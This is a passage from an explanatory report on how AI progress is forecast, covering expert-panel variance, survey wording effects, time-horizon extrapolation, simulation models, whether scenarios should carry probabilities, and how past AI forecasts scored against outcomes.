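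In a small example of how the two kinds of spread add up, three experts forecast the same quantity, measured as a percentage, and each considers two outcomes equally likely. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

| Expert | Possible outcomes | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 or 16 | 10 | 36 |
| B | 12 or 28 | 20 | 64 |
| C | 20 or 40 | 30 | 100 |

The law of total variance states that the variance of the pooled distribution equals the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means:

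Var(X) = E[Var(X | expert)] + Var(E[X | expert])

The average of the experts' variances is (36 + 64 + 100) / 3, or 66.7. Their means are 10, 20 and 30, so the variance of the means is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, also 66.7. The total is 133.3, which matches the variance of all six outcomes treated as one list. Half of it comes from the experts' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. If all three had centred on 20 and kept their individual spreads, the panel's median would still be 20, but the total variance would be 66.7.

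The real panel comes close to this even split. Across the LEAP questions that allow the calculation, each expert's own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%. A ministry that consults a single panellist will therefore typically see about half of the panel's variance, or a standard deviation about 30% smaller. On work hours, disagreement's share rises from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030, so relying on one adviser becomes riskier for later dates.

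The split depends on the fitted curves, whose shape beyond the 25th and 75th percentiles is a guess at what each expert thinks. The pooled range is also not the best possible forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite work showing that pooling several well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces one that is not calibrated.

"The median expert" is a statistical construction too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert sees a 25% chance that leading AI companies will be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25% chance that they will be worth $21 million or more. These figures are the medians of the panel's 25th and 75th percentile forecasts, calculated separately, so no single expert may have given both.

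### How wording moves the answers

In spring 2026, LEAP panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures assume this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the chances for each date by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s, several years after the reported median.

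LEAP's definition is also demanding, because the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast on the public platform Metaculus was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Metaculus's definition includes robotics, which LEAP's leaves out, but does not require the system to carry out long projects. Differences between the two groups of forecasters and between the definitions probably each explain some of the seventeen-year gap.

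A comparison within one survey removes much of that ambiguity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, final version 2025) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so reaching the first milestone should mean reaching the second, or being very near it. Yet the survey's medians were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second.

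*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption should not have affected their answers. The raw medians Adamczewski reports show how unstable those answers were.

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

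Changing how the question was asked moved researchers' typical forecast for machines doing every task by 20 years. Those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% typically said 20 years away. Those given the same definition but asked for the probability by a given year typically said 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years.

Nobody has fully explained the larger gap between tasks and occupations. Respondents considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) before the question about full automation of occupations, and thinking about a surgeon's work may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Like the 2023 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found much later dates for occupations than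 for tasks. Its 352 respondents put a 50% chance of full automation of occupations 122 years away.

Adamczewski proposes merging the two questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He suggests this because six of the seven papers he found that quoted either result gave only the one for tasks, so most readers had seen the earlier date without the later one. Merging the questions makes the headline result harder to misuse, but it also hides from planners how much the answers depend on the wording.

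Surveys can use the same abbreviation for different definitions. The survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used "HLMI" for human-level machine intelligence, which required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a much lower bar than every task. Forecasters can also interpret the same definition differently. In a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. In their written reasons, the experts generally took such an acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. A related problem arose in LEAP, which asked what share of panellists would choose each of three scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal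 Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities.

The pilot also tested a way to find the source of a disagreement. When the forecasters assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median probability for the acceleration barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' more than doubled, to 18%. This suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would reach that level, but the evidence is weak because there were only eighteen participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

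### Extending a trend

Extrapolation seems to avoid these problems, because the forecaster starts from measurements. If a quantity H doubles every d days, then after t days it will be

H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d)

METR's time horizon table of January 2026 gives three doubling times (d) for the 50% horizon, depending on where the fit begins: 89 days for data since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days for the full series since 2019. Extrapolating three years (1,096 days) from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 gives the following results.

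| Data used | Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Horizon in February 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 12.3 | about 61,000 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 8.4 | about 4,000 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 5.6 | about 580 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the results are about thirty years of work, two years, and three to four months. The highest is about a hundred times the lowest, entirely because the fits start on different dates. This ratio doubles about every 163 days.

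The long window includes more data, and forecasters who use it are less likely to mistake a burst for a lasting change. The short window reflects how companies build AI systems now, but it includes fewer models. Statistics alone cannot settle which window gives the better forecast, because that depends on whether whatever sped up progress in 2024 will continue.

Longer horizons are also harder to measure. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its May 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". Every figure in the table's last column is therefore far above what METR can now measure reliably.

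The projected date also depends on the required success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the same model's horizon at 80% reliability was 3 hours and 6 minutes, less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, or about ten months if the horizon doubles every 131 days. An employer who needs work done correctly four times in five would have to add at least that long to any date based on the 50% horizon.

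Expert forecasts from the same wave of LEAP can be compared with extrapolation. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days would take it to 3.7, 5.8 and 10.9 hours respectively by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, lower than even the slowest doubling time implies. The comparison is approximate because the doubling times come from the 50% horizon, but it suggests that the typical panellist expected the trend to slow.

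Forecasters still have to judge what a projected time horizon implies for outcomes planners care about, such as the full automation of AI research. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considered it unlikely that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Even if AI did, the paper considered it unlikely that full automation of AI research would follow in the time left. The first judgement may need revising because it predates the systems of 2026. The second would still require judgement even if the trend held well.

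### Simulating many futures

A forecaster can use a simulation to combine several uncertain inputs. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value from each distribution, calculates the date when AI would reach the milestone, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach the milestone by a given year is the forecast probability that it will happen by then.

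Nine runs are enough to show the procedure. Suppose AI can replace a company's programmers once its time horizon reaches a certain length. Suppose also that this length is equally likely to be one month, one year or ten years of work, and that the three doubling times are equally likely. Each cell gives the number of years from February 2026 until AI reaches the required length, starting from a time horizon of 12 hours.

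| Doubling time | One month needed | One year needed | Ten years needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 131 days | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 196 days | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

The median wait is 2.6 years, which puts the date in autumn 2028. Dropping the shortest and longest waits leaves seven of the nine, so there is a 78% chance that the date falls between mid-2027 and early 2030.

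The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used this method for its original forecast of when AI would match the best human programmers. The forecast's inputs included the horizon such a system would need, the current doubling time, and whether doublings would get faster. In a large share of the runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The OECD later used the same formula for its accelerating scenario.

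In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of that forecast, mainly of its accelerating curve. He argued that the team had given little justification for the curve, that it fitted the historical data poorly, and that it made the forecast strangely insensitive to how capable AI was at the start. The last point can be checked against the middle cell of the nine-run example, which has a 131-day doubling time and one year of work needed. If the starting horizon had been one minute instead of 12 hours, the wait would grow by 3.4 years with a fixed doubling time, but by only about one year if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. Even an endless series of these shrinking doublings takes no more than 1,310 days, so a model with this curve will produce an early date from almost any starting point.

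Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's creators, agreed with some of the criticisms, and the team made corrections. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that if AI can eventually do any task that people can do, however long, then its horizon must at some point grow faster than a fixed doubling time allows. That argument is sound, and it gives a reason to include acceleration among the possibilities. But it doesn't establish whether acceleration has begun or whether 10% per doubling is the right rate, and the early dates depend on both.

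In December 2025, the team replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says the new model estimated when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model still used time horizons, but now to help estimate how much effective compute such a system would need. Effective compute combines hardware with better algorithms. If a developer doubles its computing power and also halves the computing power needed for a given result, its effective compute quadruples. Because the model ties progress to effective compute instead of the calendar, a slowdown in investment delays the forecast date, which a plain horizon trend would miss.

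The 2026 update changed the model again, and the team reports better modelling and evidence. The update's title mentions uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work) and revenue, which are both more direct evidence of AI's usefulness to companies than a test score is. The team's dates moved only slightly in this update, after moving later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records.

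### Uncertainty about the model itself

The 78% range in the nine-run example accounts for uncertainty about the doubling time and the required horizon, but not for the chance that the model has the wrong form. If each doubling is 10% faster than the last, the same nine combinations give a median of late 2027 instead of autumn 2028. If AI companies run short of chips or money, all nine dates could be too early.

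The trend calculation has the same weakness. Carried forward three years, METR's factor-of-two error bars turn the 89-day projection into a range of about 30,000 to 120,000 hours and the 196-day projection into one of about 290 to 1,160 hours. These ranges are far from overlapping, and a reader who sees only one would not know that starting the data at a different date gives the other. The law of total variance applies here too, with models in place of experts, and a range from one model leaves out the variance between models.

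Published ranges usually leave out uncertainty about the form of the model, because a simulation can draw only from possibilities that somebody has written down. A forecaster can include some of this uncertainty by adding an accelerating curve as another input, as the AI Futures Project did. But nobody has a complete list of the alternatives, and the weights on them are judgements, so running the simulation a million times instead of a thousand makes its percentiles more precise but no more likely to be right.

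Survey charts can be similarly misleading. Grace and colleagues drew a 95% band around their combined forecast to show how much it might shift with a different sample of researchers. The band was narrow because there were so many respondents. Adamczewski points out that a range containing 95% of the individual forecasts would have covered almost the whole chart. A pooled distribution such as LEAP's represents uncertainty better because experts reason from different models and their disagreement widens the range, but it still doesn't account for mistakes that most of them share.

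Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups challenge the core assumptions of influential AI forecasting models, vary them openly and compare the predictions with what happens. Until then, a planner can roughly allow for the chance that a model is wrong. Suppose the ministry's adviser gives the nine-run model a 70% chance of being roughly right, and thinks that if it is wrong, the date has only a 20% chance of falling between mid-2027 and early 2030. The chance that the range contains the true date is then 0.7 × 78% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 61%. The 70% and 20% are guesses, but leaving them out means assuming the model is certainly right.

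## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The ministry's adviser can put a rough probability, such as 61%, on a range of dates. The OECD and GO-Science both deliberately gave no probabilities for their scenarios.

Hobbs and colleagues did not assign probabilities because they concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios, and that it would be difficult to say how likely each one was. The experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own forecasts for 2030, partly because developments that nobody has thought of could affect AI. GO-Science states only that likelihoods were outside the scope of its report. That is easier to accept because its scenarios are meant for testing policies, and a department can find that its policy would fail in Take-Off without knowing how likely that scenario is.

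Scenario planners also have an older objection, that people who see probabilities will plan for the most likely scenario and ignore the rest. Suppose Slow Burn is given a 40% chance and Take-Off a 5% chance. A busy official might read only Slow Burn. But if the department's plan would lose £20 million in Slow Burn and £1 billion in Take-Off, the expected losses are £8 million and £50 million, so the official would have skipped the scenario with the larger expected loss.

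This is probably a fair account of how busy people read. But the official's mistake was to look at the probabilities without the losses, and you need both to see that Take-Off is the bigger problem. Even Shell's planners used odds to show how far-fetched their "three miracles" scenario was.

### The weights that readers supply

The main argument for publishing probabilities is that planners will use some anyway. Anyone who divides a budget between preparations for different futures is weighting those futures, whether or not they write the weights down.

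Suppose a department has £30 million to prepare for GO-Science's five scenarios and, having no probabilities, splits it equally between them. Take-Off gets £6 million. But GO-Science also groups the scenarios into three capability trajectories, and Take-Off is the only scenario in the third. A department that splits the money equally between trajectories will spend £10 million on Take-Off. The first department has given Take-Off a weight of 20% and the second 33%, although both think they have avoided judging likelihood. The Department of Health and Social Care dropped the two slow scenarios from its own exercise, which in effect gave them no weight.

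It is also hard to write about the future without judging likelihood. GO-Science's key findings, for example, include a statement that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030. Even "plausible" implies a minimum probability, because nobody would call a one-in-a-billion future plausible, but readers can't tell whether that minimum is 1% or 10%.

Some AI scenario reports discuss how probable their scenarios are. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, appliedAI Institute's outlook for decision-makers, sets out three projections that differ in how fast AI capabilities grow and has a chapter on how probable they are. It looks only three years ahead, which makes probabilities easier to judge than they would be for 2030 or 2035.

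### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued in public over whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published forty scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say which were more likely. In 2001 it used these scenarios and climate models to project that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100.

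Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *What Is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?* (2001). He argued that policymakers had to judge how serious the danger was, and that if the experts would not estimate the likelihoods, people who knew less would. The temperature range shows how much could depend on their guesses. A reader who assumes that every temperature in it is equally likely will put the chance of more than 5°C of warming at 18%, while one who assumes that the middle is most likely, with the chances falling steadily to zero at each end, will put it below 7%.

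Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but the next century will happen only once. Each scenario also depends on linked assumptions about society, the economy and technology, so analysts cannot assign probabilities to them separately and combine these as if the assumptions were independent. They feared that experts would produce spurious numbers and that readers would stop taking the uncertainty seriously.

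The argument about repeated experiments is too broad. It would rule out probabilities for any one-off event, but people can put useful probabilities on such events, at least over short periods. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes a tournament, set up by an American intelligence research agency, in which volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Tunisia's president fleeing into exile within six months. The best of Tetlock's volunteers scored 30% better than CIA analysts who had access to classified information. Scoblic and Tetlock add that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing when the event is three to five years away. Grübler and Nakicenovic therefore had a stronger case against probabilities for 2100 than their argument about repeated experiments suggests. The same difficulty applies to many of the AI outcomes that governments plan for,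 which are also at least three to five years away.

Granger Morgan and David Keith took Schneider's side in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008). They argued that a handful of detailed storylines makes users overconfident, because the futures they describe come to mind too easily. They also addressed a confusion in the earlier exchange by explaining that the interval between two emissions paths can have a real probability, even though the chance that the future will match any one path exactly is practically zero.

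### What a probability can attach to

The same reasoning applies to storylines such as *AI 2027*, which become less likely with each added step. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has about an 11% chance.

Suppose a planner has four storylines with chances of 11%, 5%, 3% and 1%, which total 20%. If the planner assumes that one of the four must come true and scales the figures up to total 100%, the first storyline's chance rises from 11% to 55%. The plan then leaves out the 80% chance that none of the four happens.

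Probabilities sum to 100% only across classes of futures that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Removing detail from a storyline can turn it into such a class. A forecaster could not usefully give a probability for the whole plot of *AI 2027*, but could give one for "AI systems do most of the research at the leading AI company by the end of 2027" and assign the remaining probability to "they do not".

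LEAP has used classes of this kind. In results the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, panellists forecast where AI would rank in 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale of technologies by their effect on society. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to Level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, leaving 30% for all the lower levels. The figures sum to 100% because AI can have only one rank, but people in 2040 may disagree about what that rank is.

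#### Testing the two scenario sets

GO-Science describes its scenarios as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, so they fail both parts of the test. It expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios or to pass from one to another. In its 2024 report, GO-Science had gone further, writing that none of the scenarios would describe the real future. If so, each complete narrative has a probability of about zero, and there is no point in asking which is most likely.

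The three capability trajectories behind the scenarios are better suited to probabilities. They exclude one another reasonably well, but they leave gaps between "a minority" of cognitive tasks, "most" and "virtually all". AI that beat experts at exactly half of all cognitive tasks and failed badly at the rest would not fit any of the three. A forecaster would need firm boundaries between the trajectories before assigning probabilities to them.

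Hobbs and colleagues do not claim that the OECD's four paces (stalls, slows, continues and accelerates) cover every possible future. A path that changes pace partway could belong to "continues" at first and "stalls" later. Sorting futures by where AI ends up solves this problem. The following table does so using the length of software task, measured in hours of human work, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The probabilities are invented.

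| Task length in mid-2030 | OECD scenario whose estimate falls here | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 24 hours | Stalls | 10% |
| 24 to 168 hours | Slows | 30% |
| 168 to 8,760 hours | Continues | 40% |
| Over 8,760 hours | Accelerates | 20% |

Every possible result belongs in exactly one row, even if the pace changes along the way. A planner can also add rows together, which here gives a 60% chance that AI can do software tasks longer than 168 hours, about a month of full-time work.

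The table has drawbacks too. Someone would have to build much longer tests than METR's current ones to determine which row came true. It also leaves out the abilities that matter most to some planners. The OECD's "Forgetful AI" could share a row with a system that learns on the job, and a hospital would need to know which one it was getting.

So the OECD and GO-Science were right not to attach percentages to their narratives, mainly because the narratives are not a set of outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 100%. Uncertainty is a weaker reason, since a wide range can express it. Simple classes of outcome, such as the rows in the table, can still be given probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues came close to doing this when they reported that their interviewees leaned towards "slows" and "continues", which readers will naturally treat as a ranking. Asking each of the nine experts for four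 probabilities would have been more useful.

### When a share of votes looks like a probability

A survey can ask for numbers and still get the wrong ones, as LEAP's first wave did in 2025. Panellists read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute announced that the average expert put the chance of rapid progress at 23% and of slow progress at 28%.

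The panellists had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress.

Suppose two experts are asked what percentage of a panel will choose "rapid" to describe AI progress. The first is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects opinions to differ and thinks 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. The second thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, even though only the second thinks rapid progress is possible.

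The second expert is sure that the true share will be either 0% or 100%, but her best answer lies between them because LEAP scored this question by squared error. Squared error penalises one large miss more than several small ones, so she does best by giving the average of the two shares, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If the penalty had been the size of the miss, her best answer would have been 0%.

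More generally, if p is an expert's probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b is the share she expects to choose it if it doesn't, then

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The survey collected only the left-hand side. Different assumptions about a and b turn the same 23% into very different probabilities.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing it if it doesn't (b) | Implied probability (p) |
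| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

In the first row, where the panel is always unanimous and always right, the published figure equals the probability. The figure could be too high or too low in the other rows.

Critics raised the problem in November 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. They also said the institute should have explained that panellists had to choose the best match of three scenarios, so even someone who expected almost no progress would have to pick "slow". Their other objection was that the slow scenario still required a good deal of progress, and presenting it as the minimum might have raised people's expectations.

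A LEAP report co-author immediately accepted the point about the best match but at first defended the use of probabilities. He replied that asking people to predict their peers' verdict is an established way to reward accuracy when a question has no objective answer. He also answered that some participants had thought AI could already do what the slow scenario described. By early December the institute had corrected the text, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

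The institute had a reasonable motive for the design, since forecasters in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, and nobody could score the forecasts without an agreed verdict. But correcting the report's wording cannot establish how respondents understood the question. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and others probably did too, since the institute itself had described it wrongly. The 23% is therefore poor evidence of the experts' views under either wording. The error affected one of eighteen questions, and LEAP's other forecasts do not depend on it.

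The institute could have avoided the ambiguity by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would choose "rapid", which either happens or doesn't. Its question about artificial general intelligence in the 2026 wave has this form. In the same wave, the institute also asked when panellists expected the rapid scenario. Nobody is likely to mistake a year for a share of votes, although the answers still depend on how each panellist interprets a long description.

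### Attaching forecast questions to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with forecasts, without giving any scenario a probability. They think scenarios show planners too much of the future to act on, while forecasts show too little. They suggest that analysts write a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, ask good forecasters to answer them, and watch which scenario the answers favour.

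Each question has to pass the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant. "Will British unemployment exceed 7% in any quarter of 2028, according to the official statistics?" passes this test, but "Will AI transform the British economy?" does not.

Their example uses four scenarios that RAND wrote for China in 2050, named Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding China. For Triumphant China, they suggest asking whether China will control a particular Taiwanese-held island at the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network will have a larger African audience than Voice of America. If forecasters raised the probability that China would control the island from 10% to 20%, the American navy would want to know at once. That change alone should not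 convince anyone that China will be triumphant in 2050, but if the forecasts for the whole cluster rose together, American planners might reconsider their strategy before any of the events happened.

A question helps to distinguish two scenarios only if a given answer is more likely in one than in the other. A question about test results in 2028 would do little to distinguish GO-Science's Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, which have the same capability score. It would be more useful to ask whether two American companies will take more than 80% of the revenue from frontier AI in 2028. A planner might reasonably put the chance of that at 70% if the world is heading towards Transformation Economy and 15% if it is heading towards Augmented Growth.

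Those two percentages are the difficult part of the method. Forecasters can estimate the probability of each event, and the outcomes will later show how accurate they were. But someone must also judge how strongly each event points to a scenario years or decades away, and no early result can confirm that judgement. Scoblic and Tetlock also compare a varied cluster to a portfolio of uncorrelated investments, which isn't quite right, because events that all point to the same scenario should tend to happen together. Planners need to avoid questions whose answers are correlated for some other reason. For example, three questions that all depend on next year's price of computer chips provide little more information than one.

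The questions may also miss what planners care about. *Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats this as a measurement problem and uses Tetlock's clusters. An idea such as "US–China tensions" is too vague to forecast, so analysts must find observable quantities that stand in for it. More precise quantities capture less of the idea, so analysts use a cluster of them to try to recover some of its breadth.

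#### The AI Pathways workshop

In spring 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, tried a similar combination in their AI Pathways project. Metaculus reports that the organisers began with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and whether laboratories and countries cooperated or competed. Experts listed developments that could push the world towards each scenario and ranked them by importance. The organisers matched the top twenty or so with possible policies and wrote forecast questions, which teams answered over a two-day workshop. Each team included at least one of Metaculus's professional forecasters.

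The organisers defined their terms carefully. A "moderate catastrophe", for instance, was a disaster, or a series of disasters within thirty days, that led a senior leader of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. An organisation counted as being at the forefront of AI if it had done a training run with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the first transformative system.

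In one result, the median chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront in 2030 was 51% under one policy on computer hardware and 68% under the other. A comparison like this is more useful to a government than the probability of a whole scenario, because it estimates what the government's own decision would change. However, the evidence is thin. About twenty people took part, and on average only five or six answered each question, so one person changing their mind could move a median by several points. Metaculus warns that the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience".

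The workshop also departed from Scoblic and Tetlock's plan. Scoblic and Tetlock wanted questions that events would soon settle, but the hardware question looked seven years ahead, well past the point at which they say even the best forecasters struggle. Nobody can check the forecasts before 2030, and even then, it will be possible to check only the one for the policy that governments chose.

One team wrote a full story for its scenario, in which the world agrees to a lasting pause in AI development. In the story, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in 2026, the scandal unites governments, and a treaty bans the largest training runs. By then, China has still not trained a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system at the time of the workshop. That detail was out of date by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with the best American ones.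 A lasting pause by 2030 is still possible, even though the story can no longer come true as written.

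## How AI forecasts and scenarios have compared with events

A detail in the AI Pathways story quickly went out of date, but one wrong detail is a poor test of a forecaster. A fair test needs many forecasts and a scoring rule set before the outcomes are known.

### Scoring a range by hand

The simplest test of a set of 80% ranges is coverage, the share of them that contain the outcome, which should be about 80%. But forecasters can raise coverage just by widening their ranges. Many AI forecasts concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and a forecaster who predicts that every benchmark score will fall between 0% and 100% gets 100% coverage but provides no information.

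The interval score avoids this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an 80% range from l to u,

score = (u − l) + 10 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

and a lower score is better. The multiplier of 10 makes honesty pay, much as LEAP's scoring rule does for percentiles. Raising the top of the range by one point costs one point and saves ten if the outcome is higher still, so it is worth doing only while there is more than a 10% chance of that.

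Suppose two forecasters at the start of 2025 predicted the best AI scores at the end of that year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions. Both centred their ranges on the median forecasts in a real survey, 40% for FrontierMath and 62% for Cybench, but one gave much narrower ranges. The actual scores were 40.7% and 82%.

| Benchmark and result | Narrow ranges | Score | Wide ranges | Score |
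| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, 40.7% | 35% to 45% | 10 | 18% to 62% | 44 |
| Cybench, 82% | 57% to 67% | 10 + 10 × 15 = 160 | 40% to 84% | 44 |
| Average | | 85 | | 44 |

The confident forecaster beats the other forecaster by 34 points on the first benchmark but loses by 116 on the second, so she needs at least four results like the first for every one like the second to come out ahead. A third person who answered "0% to 100%" both times would average 100, which is worse than either forecaster's average.

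The usual measure for forecasts of single events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance to something that happened scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the first 38 questions to be settled, all by mid-2025.

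On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

| Result that AI reached | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

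The Olympiad question gives a Brier score of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, where 1 is the worst possible.

By contrast, the same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

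The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. A general tendency to expect fast technical progress would explain this pattern about as well as special insight into AI, although two climate questions are limited evidence. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

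Both beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. AI benchmarks fit neither description, and a forecast of no change would have done very badly on them. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that continued the current trend.

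### Forecasts for 2025

In one survey, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025, and some added 80% ranges to their central forecasts. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares their forecasts with the results.

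| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: machine learning research, where human experts score 1 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
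| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Across the seven rows, about 702 of the 906 ranges (77%) contained the outcome. The ranges appear very well calibrated, more so than experience in other fields would suggest, but they concern only seven outcomes. If the three companies had earned $20 billion instead of $30 billion, dozens of misses would have been hits. Only about a third of the people who answered each question gave a range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld outcome, from 66.3%, after first publishing the results, so that row's coverage may be based on the older figure.

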